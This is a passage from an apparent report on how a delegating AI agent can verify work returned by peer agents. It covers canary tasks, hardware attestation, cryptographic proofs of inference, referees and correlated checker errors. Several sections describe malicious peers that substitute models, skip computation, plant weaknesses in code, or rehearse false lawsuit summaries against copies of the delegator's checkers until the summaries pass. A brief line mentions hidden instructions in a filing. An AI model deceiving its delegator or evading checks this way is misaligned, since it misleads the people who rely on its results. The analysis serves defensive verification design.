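The rule makes the delegator notice a missing check before any data leaves. But correct pieces can still combine into a wrong answer. If the agent divides the search among twelve courts and the important lawsuit is in a thirteenth, the final list will be incomplete even if every peer does its piece perfectly. The agent has to check the division of the work as well as the pieces.

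Some work also stays subjective no matter how finely it is divided. Tomašev and colleagues would give some of these subjective pieces to people. They add that for short, low-stakes tasks, arranging and checking the delegation can take more effort than the task is worth.

When the delegator can't check a result itself, they suggest third-party auditors, cryptographic proofs, or a panel of agents rewarded for giving the majority answer. That reward could backfire in a search for lawsuits, because an agent that finds an obscure case most of the panel overlooked would miss out on the reward.

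Subcontractors complicate the rule further. If the research company hires another peer, Tomašev and colleagues would have the company check that peer's work and send the firm a signed record of the check. The record shows only that the company claims to have checked, so the firm still has to trust the company unless it can repeat the check itself.

The framework is a proposal, and the paper doesn't measure how often agents can divide real jobs into pieces they can check.

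### Three tiers of verification

Checking every result thoroughly would make many small jobs pointless, so in *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* Wang and colleagues match the amount of checking to the risk.

| Tier | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Finding public information | Reputation and a basic signed receipt |
| 2, medium risk | Summarizing private material | Canary tasks, a signed receipt and policy tags |
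| 3, high risk | Making a booking | Attestation and signed records of tool use, sometimes with a notary's proof |

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running. The delegator asks for it before sending sensitive data.

Most of this evidence is about the peer or how it did the work, not the answer. Tier 1 relies on the peer's past. In tier 2, the peer has to pass its canaries before it receives the full job, so the order reveals which work is real. After the job, the delegator checks the signatures and whether the peer supplied the evidence its tier requires, but a peer could pass all these checks and still return a false lawsuit summary.

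Choosing the tier by the type of task can also be a serious mistake. The lawsuit search looks like a search for public information, which would put it in tier 1, but a wrong answer could cost the firm the whole value of the purchase. Wang and colleagues do say the choice should depend on the possible damage, so a careful delegator would put the search in tier 3.

They tested part of the design in a simulator. The simulated user asked for a marketing poster to be made and published, which required one peer to make the image and another to publish it. Each run covered 60 seconds and included 20 to 200 peers, about 70% of them image generators and the rest publishers. Up to half the peers were attackers whose misleading advertisements moved them up the search results.

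Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a peer. The simpler method took the top search result for each step. The other gave canaries to a few of the top image generators, moved on to the next if one failed, and applied the tier 3 rules to publishing. In runs with 100 peers, the simpler method's success rate collapsed as the share of attackers rose, while the method with canaries held up much better. The paper plots these rates but gives no percentages in the text.

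In another set of runs, peers' abilities changed over time, and choosing a peer whose advertisement was out of date failed 60% of the time. Letting advertisements expire after about 15 seconds gave most of the available gain in reliability without too much extra network traffic.

All of these runs were simulated, with no real agents. No model drew a poster, and a single score represented how well a peer matched the request. The simulated attackers lied about their abilities, which a canary is good at exposing. The paper describes no runs in which a peer passes its canary and then falsifies the real job. The results therefore support testing peers before giving them work, but they give little evidence of whether the delegator would notice a poisoned result.

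### Checking the date parser

When the repaired parser comes back, the firm's agent runs the tests. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the parser now reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. It treats the first number as the month unless that number is above 12, so it still reads 25/04 correctly.

This patch gets 132 of the 365 dates in a year wrong. These are the 144 dates with a day of 12 or less, minus the 12, such as 04/04, that are the same either way. Five tests with random dates would all miss the fault about 11% of the time, and ten would miss it about 1% of the time. But contract deadlines often fall at the end of a month, and if the tests use only dates like 30/06 and 31/12, the patch will pass no matter how many are run.

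So the firm's agent should invent test dates with a day of 12 or less. It should also withhold a few tests from the peer, so that a lazy peer can't write code just to pass them. Then it can run the old and new parsers on the real contracts and check any date that the old one read correctly and the new one reads differently.

Replicas work well here too. The agent can send the same stripped function to three peers, run all three patches on the contracts locally, and compare the resulting dates. The patches may look different, but the dates should match exactly. If they don't match for a contract, somebody can read it. But if all three peers make the same assumption about 03/04, the dates will match even if that assumption is wrong.

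Tomašev and colleagues also list the risk that a peer hides a weakness in working code to exploit later, which tests of the dates won't find. Zhu and Cai mention the diff, a list of which lines changed, as another reason coding work can be easier to verify. A date parser doesn't need the internet, so the agent can reject a patch that opens a connection. It should also run the accepted code in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without network access.

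### Checking the lawsuit summary

For the lawsuits, the firm's agent can require a case number, a status and a link to the filing for every entry, and open each link. This would expose an invented lawsuit or a live case that the peer describes as over, but not a lawsuit the peer left out, because there would be no link to open.

To look for omissions, the agent can divide the search by court and year and rerun some of the pieces through its own account. If the peer leaves out one lawsuit and the agent reruns a fifth of the pieces, chosen at random after the peer has replied, the agent has a 20% chance of finding the omission. Rerunning every piece would do better, but it would leave the firm little reason to use a peer for the search.

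The agent could also send the search to three peers, keep every lawsuit that any of them reports, and open the filings to remove false ones. A majority vote would throw out a lawsuit that only one peer found. If each peer independently misses a particular lawsuit 10% of the time, a majority vote loses it 2.8% of the time, while the combined list loses it only 0.1% of the time. Even if one peer is malicious and always leaves it out, the combined list misses it only 1% of the time. However, the firm has to tell three peers the target's name instead of one.

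However, the peers' chances of missing a lawsuit may not be independent. If the target was once sued under a former trading name, three peers that search only for the current name will all miss the case, and so will the firm's agent when it reruns their searches.

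## The case for hardware and cryptographic proof

Checking the lawsuit summary is hard because the firm would have to repeat much of the search to notice a missing case. The firm could instead demand evidence of how the peer produced the summary. Suppose its lawyers have tested a model on fifty companies whose lawsuits they already know, and it rarely missed a case. If the peer can prove that it ran that exact model, with the same instructions, on the filings the firm specified, those tests are good evidence of how complete the new summary is. An ordinary signature can't prove this, because the peer can sign the output of any model.

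Some of the same technology also hides the payload from the peer's operator. That would help protect the target's name, which the firm could not remove from its request.

### How attestation works

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Intel's part, called TDX, runs a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory. The computer's own operating system never holds the keys, so the operator can run the virtual machine but can't read or alter its contents.

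Before it sends any data, the delegator has to confirm that the enclave is real and is running the right program. This takes four steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The delegator sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a public key created inside the enclave. The random number stops the peer from reusing an old report.
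3. The delegator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with those of programs it has approved. It checks a similar report from the GPU.
4. If everything matches, the delegator encrypts the payload with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

The firm could then send the target's name to a research company whose own staff cannot read it.

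### What confidential GPUs cost

Language models usually run on GPUs, so the protection must also cover the links between the CPU and the GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts those links. This encryption causes most of the slowdown, while the GPU's own calculations run at almost full speed.

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with the protection and 3.45 without. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 of these instructions took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the instructions into one reduced that to 1.04 times. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, including 1.5% for a model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs. Unmodified software could lose 30% to 40%.

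They work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures. Measured losses on the H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, are somewhat higher. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as the GPU handled more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5% to 20.2% with many simultaneous requests. Even a 20% loss would raise the price of a job by only about a quarter.

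### Attacks by the machine's owner

These studies measure speed. Asad and Grunseid state that they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker, and on a remote peer, the possible attacker owns the machine.

In 2025, university researchers published several attacks that require physical access and fairly cheap equipment. They put a device between the processor and its memory chips, then recorded or altered the encrypted traffic. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so patterns in the traffic can reveal secrets. In some cases the secrets included the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a program that runs outside any enclave, and the report will pass the delegator's checks.

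Chip makers generally say that enclaves are not designed to stop physical attacks. This may be acceptable if the peer rents its machine from a large cloud company that controls who enters the building, but it is a serious weakness if the machine belongs to a stranger, who can open the case at any time. The firm needs to know where the machine is, and a standard attestation report doesn't normally establish that.

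Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that enclaves also depend on the chip maker's keys and firmware. A flaw in either can break the protection without anyone touching the machine.

### Proofs that are cheaper to check than the work

With verifiable computing, the delegator relies on a mathematical proof instead of trusting a chip. The peer returns the proof with its answer, and checking the proof takes much less computation than the original work.

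A method that Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how this is possible. Suppose a peer claims that *AB* = *C*, where *A*, *B* and *C* are grids of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers. Recomputing *C* in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. The delegator can instead choose a random column *v* of 5,000 zeros and ones, keep it secret until the peer has answered, and check whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

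This takes about 75 million multiplications. If any entry in *C* is wrong, a check with a random *v* catches the error at least half the time, so the chance that twenty independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million.

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying grids like these, so proof systems can use related random checks. The delegator doesn't need a copy of the model. Its owner publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In the notation of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the peer proves that

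*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the answer, *F* the procedure for running the model, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed that settles which words the model picks.

The peer must not choose the seed. Otherwise a malicious peer could generate a hundred summaries with the approved model and return one that omits the worst lawsuit. In Sable, the client contributes a random number to the seed. The proof also covers where the model stopped writing, so a peer can't cut an answer short. Solberg notes that a peer could still refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes, and recommends counting refusals.

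A zero-knowledge proof does all this without revealing the weights to the delegator, but it doesn't hide the delegator's data from the peer. The peer has to read *x* to run the model, and in the lawsuit search *x* includes the target's name.

### What a proof costs now

Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Solberg compares it with Sable and the 2024 system zkLLM.

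| System | Model | Tokens processed | Proving time | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds | A100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds | H100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds | RTX PRO 6000 |

Progress has been rapid. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its rate of about 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. The speeds aren't directly comparable because the GPUs differ and the systems prove different things.

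Producing a proof still takes far more computation than producing the answer. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable compared with his own software for running the model, but the figure is about 90 compared with a faster standard server. Even so, a Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is trivial for an acquisition.

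Checking an answer mainly saves on equipment. Sable's checker needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights, but it takes 19 seconds on one processor core, whereas a GPU produces the answer in less than two seconds.

Text length is a bigger obstacle than price. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or about two pages. Sable ran out of GPU memory at around 32,000 tokens, so the firm would have to prove the summary of each long filing separately.

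The systems also differ in how much of a reply they check. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that a standard FlashProve proof checks one token and that an optional mode checks the whole reply by a looser rule. Sable checks the whole reply but isn't zero-knowledge. Anyone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could work out the model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

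These proofs cover a single model's answer, not an agent's use of tools. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof for a coding assistant's whole run, which took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round most fractions after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 makes 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

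GPUs use many more digits, but the same thing happens. They add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they handle at once. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks next when two are almost tied, and then every later word can change too. Two honest peers can therefore return different summaries from the same model, prompt and seed.

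Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, in which each calculation has only one right answer. But the converted model behaves slightly differently from the original. When Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5 with the original, the two chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the original scored 83.2% and the converted model 81.8%. The firm's lawyers would have to test the converted model, because the proof covers that version.

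Song proposes keeping ordinary arithmetic and allowing for rounding errors. The peer commits to a record of its computation, and the proof checks randomly chosen parts of it. With the default settings, a peer can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing the share it can skip to 10% requires 2,073 checks instead of 315. Song's main complete test took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

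Any allowance for rounding also lets peers cheat to some extent. Song estimated how much computation a peer could skip by ignoring the parts of a text that affect the answer least. For texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, an ideal version of this cheat could skip 34% to 55% of the computation while changing the outputs no more than rounding does.

### Fingerprints and referees

A fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading and writing, requires much less computation than a cryptographic proof. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the peer stores a compressed fingerprint as it runs the model. A checker with its own copy of the model processes the prompt and answer, then compares its activations with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. This is much faster than generating the answer because the checker already has all the words and can process them together. The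 paper reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

Those tests don't cover every cheat. A malicious peer could write a false summary itself and then run the approved model over it to get genuine activations. To catch this, the checker must also test whether the model would have produced those words. As Song notes, the checker needs the weights and the full text, so this method doesn't work for a closed model and exposes the payload to any outside checker.

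Refereed computation uses a second peer instead. Both peers run the same program, and the delegator accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their records differ. For a job of 1,000 steps, the referee can ask both peers for a hash of their state after step 500. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half. Repeating this halving finds the disputed step in about ten questions.

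*Verde* (2025) adapts this method to language models. It narrows the dispute to one step, and then to one operation within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. Honest peers must get identical results for this to work, so Verde includes software that keeps the order of the arithmetic the same on different hardware. The whole scheme takes at least twice as much computation as running the program once, but less than ten times as much.

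With a referee, one honest peer can win a dispute against any number of liars, whereas in a majority vote among three peers, two colluders can outvote the honest one. If every peer colludes, however, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

### Detecting a substituted model

A lazy peer can cheat without swapping the whole model. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists subtler changes, such as storing the model's numbers with fewer digits, removing some of its weights or secretly editing the prompt.

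A delegator without access to the peer's machine can still test for this by sending the same prompts many times to the peer and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing how often each answer appears. This can expose a peer that always uses a different model, but Song notes that rare substitution is undetectable from the text alone. If the peer substitutes the model on 5% of requests, the difference in the answers is a twentieth as large, and a statistical test needs roughly 400 times as many samples to find it. The peer may also recognise the test prompts, as it may recognise canaries.

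Scores on standard exams are even less sensitive. In Solberg's tests, storing the numbers in Qwen2.5 with 8 bits instead of 16 lowered its MMLU score from 83.2% to 83.0%. This 0.2-point drop is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.3 points on either score.

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can reveal that a peer ran a different model even when the delegator notices no difference in quality. The enclave's measurement, if it covers the weights, or the proof's commitment to the weights won't match the value the delegator expects. The delegator must get that expected value from a source other than the peer.

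### Computing on data the peer cannot read

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers. The delegator encrypts its prompt and keeps the key. The peer runs the model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer, which only the delegator can decrypt. Unlike an enclave, homomorphic encryption protects the prompt even if the peer's owner opens the machine.

Each encrypted number takes up much more space than an unencrypted one, and every operation on it takes many ordinary operations. Additions and multiplications are the easiest, but language models also use steps such as exponentials, which the software has to approximate with long series of additions and multiplications.

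Multi-party computation splits the data among several peers. To hide the number 7, the delegator might send 52 to one peer and −45 to another. Each share alone is random, but the two add up to 7. The peers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for each token. If all the peers combine their shares, they can read all the data.

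*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have applied both methods to language models, with significant overhead. Much of the overhead of multi-party computation comes from communication between the peers. Neither method by itself proves that a peer did the right calculation, but both prevent the peer from reading its tasks, so it can't tell which ones are canaries.

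| Method | What the delegator relies on | Extra cost | Can the operator read the payload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with a GPU | The chip maker and the machine's physical security | About 1% to 40% of throughput | Not while the enclave is secure |
| Proof of the answer | Cryptography and a published commitment | About 40 to 95 times the computation | Yes |
| Activation fingerprint | A checker with the model and the text | A quick rerun | Yes |
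| Refereed computation | At least one honest peer | 2 to 10 times the computation in total | Yes, at every peer |
| Homomorphic encryption | Cryptography | High | No |
| Multi-party computation | Peers that don't collude | High, with heavy communication | Only if the peers combine their shares |

For the lawsuit search, an enclave is the most practical of these methods today. It is the only affordable way to hide the name from the operator, and the program inside it can look up court records. A peer using homomorphic encryption couldn't search an ordinary court database for an encrypted name.

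### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or a sound attestation can show that a stated program ran on a stated input, which is enough to catch a peer that skips work. If the firm puts the filings in the prompt, the peer has to run the agreed model on their full text to produce a valid proof.

If the peer collects the filings itself, it can leave out the most damaging lawsuit and still give a valid proof that the model summarized the other eleven. A proof that covers only the model's answer doesn't show how the peer found the documents, so the firm has to see and approve the whole input. An enclave can help if the approved program also runs the search, because the operator then can't alter the pages on their way from the court's website.

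The program can still read a false page, and Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next does not prove that outside tool results are true. The model can also make a mistake when the filings are complete and accurate, and the proof will still be valid.

A proof of the answer doesn't show where the payload went, either. Song's proof shows that the provider holds a record of the right computation, but it doesn't identify the machine that did the work. The peer could have sent the filings to a subcontractor or kept a copy.

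An enclave limits what the operator can see, but the operator can still observe when messages arrive, how large they are and which websites the program contacts. The approved program may also leak data itself, by writing prompts to a log outside the enclave, putting the target's name in a web search, or following instructions hidden in a filing. The measurement would still be correct, because it identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. Before the firm approves a measurement, someone has to read the source code, confirm that it produces the measured program, and restrict where that program can send data.

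## Do different checkers make different mistakes?

Several checkers could all miss the lawsuit filed under the target's former name, and shared mistakes like this make extra checks less valuable. Suppose a check passes 30% of wrong results and the delegator adds a second check that also passes 30%. Together they pass only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but still 30% if they miss exactly the same wrong results. In that case, the delegator has paid for a second check that catches nothing new.

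People who favour panels of models expect models from different companies to make different mistakes, because separate teams trained them on different data. Sceptics answer that the models learned from much of the same text and that a hard problem is hard for all of them.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers debated this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. This makes the system much more reliable only if the versions fail independently.

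*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

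The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson counted an error in any of the 241 values each program had to produce as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same input and still give different answers. A delegator comparing their outputs would notice the difference.

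But many of the mistakes were the same, and about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common misunderstandings. The date parser's misreading of 03/04 could survive testing in the same way.

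Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others. They also say it shows only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method fails. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

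In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance test.

| Programs | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures observed |
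|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs seem to fail less often than the students' programs did, but their failures coincide far more often than they would by chance. The totals for the three languages are nearly identical, perhaps because the same few inputs caused failures in each. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions may still improve reliability even when their failures are not independent.

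### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in exam answers. They compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 71, on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, out of 14,042. The two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

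Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. People would probably agree more often than chance too. For someone delegating work, it is more worrying that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Although better models make fewer mistakes, a second good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

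Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A delegator that used one to check the other would in effect be asking the same model twice. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked any wrong answer that matched its own as correct.

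### Why later checks catch less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes how shared mistakes affect a series of checks in which the delegator accepts a result only if it passes every check.

Let α be the probability that a check passes one particular wrong result. The independent calculation gives every wrong result the same α. Han lets it vary, so that gibberish might have an α near 0 and a polished summary with one false date an α near 1. If a share *p*₀ of results is correct before any checking, and the checks never reject a correct result, then the share that is correct after *k* checks is

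*r*ₖ = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)*m*ₖ),

where *m*ₖ is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong results.

The model also includes a correlation between the verdicts of two checks on the same wrong result. A correlation of 0 means knowing one verdict does not help predict the other, and 1 means the verdicts always match. Han's main example sets *p*₀ at 0.5, the average false-accept rate at 0.3 and the correlation at 0.3. The table applies these values to 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong results.

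| Checks passed | Wrong results left, independent | Wrong results left, correlated | Share correct, independent | Share correct, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, a delegator that assumed independence would expect about two wrong results to remain, when there are really 49.

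The first check passes 30% of the wrong results. The second passes 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51% of those that reach it, the third 62%, the fifth 74% and the tenth 86%. The pass rate rises, even though the later checks are no worse than the first, because the early checks remove the errors that are easy to spot and leave mostly errors that this kind of checker tends to miss.

Some errors may get past every checker. Suppose a peer gets half of its lawsuit summaries wrong, and a tenth of the wrong ones are wrong because it searched only under the target's current name. Every checker would do the same, so more checks wouldn't catch these errors. Out of 2,000 summaries, the delegator would still accept 100 wrong ones along with the 1,000 correct ones, so no more than 91% of what it accepts would be correct. A better peer raises this limit. If 90% of its summaries are correct and the same share of the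 wrong ones have this error, the limit is 98.9%.

A delegator would struggle to tell whether its checkers have such a blind spot. Han simulated one set of checkers that always passed a tenth of the errors and another that passed the same tenth 97% of the time. Only the first set has a ceiling, at 91%. The two sets looked almost the same with five verdicts on each error and were clearly different only with 50.

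Adding checks can even lower the share of accepted results that are correct, because real checkers also reject some correct results. In one of Han's examples, the average check passes 67% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are correct rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. This happens when fewer correct results than wrong ones can pass nearly every check.

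Han tested this theory only on synthetic data. Han used eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated errors to predict that 95.4% of results would be correct after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulated errors followed the model's own assumptions, so the test shows only that the method can estimate a correlation when those assumptions hold, not that real checkers meet them or have a correlation near 0.3.

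### Nine judges and fifteen lawyers

Some measurements of real panels are discouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

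To convert correlation into a number of votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics,

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even a panel of unlimited size would be worth only about 2.6.

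The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, and the nine models might have shared a reasonable reading of them that most of the annotators didn't. That can't fully explain the result, because nine judges were also worth only about two independent ones on a separate test with fixed answers.

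Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested a subject closer to the lawsuit summary. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, without the internet or other tools. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905.

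Whether voting helps depends on what the delegator would do otherwise. The paper concludes that it does not help, and a firm that knows which model is best should use that model. But the 15 models averaged 0.746, and the vote beat 11 of them. Without knowing which model is best, a firm would do much better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, 15 random guessers would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

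### When agreement is worth something

The strongest evidence for panels comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve each problem without seeing the others' work. On 500 competition problems, all four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and those answers were 99.5% correct. On 30 harder problems from the 2024 AIME, the panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common of 12 answers from one model.

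The errors of Liu's models had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than among Kohli's judges, although the two studies used different tasks. The panel still worked because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so models that all fail on a problem will often give different numbers. Kohli's main task had only two wrong labels to choose from, so judges who failed together often chose the same one.

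Agreement was less reliable in science. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, all four models gave the same answer on only about 13% of the questions. That shared answer was wrong 23% of the time, or on 3.0% of all the questions. In the cases Liu inspected, every model had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. The panel's overall score on GPQA was 37%, which is surprisingly low for these models, so something in the set-up may have lowered it.

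Consensus is therefore most useful when peers work separately, are about equally good, and can be wrong in many different ways. Liu reports that a vote does not beat the strongest member of a very unequal panel. A vote can still help a delegator that can't tell which member is strongest, and a split vote is a reason to check the result more closely.

The firm's two subtasks don't fit these conditions very well. A date such as 03/04 has only two plausible readings, so parsers that get it wrong will agree with each other. An omitted lawsuit is worse, because peers that miss it all return nothing about it, so their summaries agree on that point. Invented lawsuits should be easier to catch by comparing summaries, since two peers that each make up a case are unlikely to make up the same one.

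### Mistakes that somebody chose

All of these studies measure honest mistakes, and their error rates don't carry over to a peer that chooses its falsehoods because they look acceptable. Han points out that a checker can be excellent on random errors and poor on those of the particular model it has to check, so its false-accept rate has to be measured on that model's own mistakes. By the same reasoning, a delegator worried about malice needs to know how often the checker accepts deliberate lies.

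Suppose a malicious peer has copies of the delegator's checkers, which is plausible if they are well-known models that anyone can rent. It writes false summaries until one passes five checks by its own copies, then sends that one. Suppose also that its false summaries vary as much in how convincing they are as the wrong results in Han's example.

A wrong summary from an honest peer would pass all five of the delegator's checks 4.9% of the time. A malicious peer needs about 20 attempts to find a summary that passes its rehearsal. By Han's formula, that summary then passes the delegator's five checks 37% of the time (*m*₁₀ ÷ *m*₅). If the peer requires ten passes in rehearsal, it needs about 55 attempts, and the summary it finds passes the delegator's checks 54% of the time. If the checks were independent, rehearsal wouldn't help, because every false summary would have the same 0.2% chance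 of passing all five.

Deliberate lies may also be easier to catch than honest mistakes in one respect. An honest peer often makes a mistake because of something it learned in training, and a checker with similar training may believe the same thing. If a peer lies about when a particular lawsuit expired, the checkers won't share that false belief, and any checker that reads the filing correctly will see the real date. A liar that doesn't look for the checkers' blind spots might therefore be caught more often than an honest peer that shares their misconceptions.

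But a malicious peer can deliberately copy a mistake that it knows the checkers make. If every model searches only under the current name, the peer can leave out the lawsuit filed under the former name. The checkers will miss the omission, and it will look like an ordinary oversight to anyone who does notice it.

### Making checkers differ

Han argues that once checks are strongly correlated, a delegator should change the model family, the evidence or the type of check instead of adding more of the same kind.

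Using different models reduces the correlation between errors, but the effect is fairly modest. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. In Kohli's formula, these correlations limit a panel of any size to about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1 independent votes. Using several models is still worthwhile. In Liu's tests on the 2024 AIME, panels of different models beat panels that repeated one equally accurate model by 12.5 to 16.7 points.

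Choosing judges from different companies adds less. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's value fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, partly because the best judges did poorly on the same items. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similarity in the Colombian test was also more closely related to ability than to vendor, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

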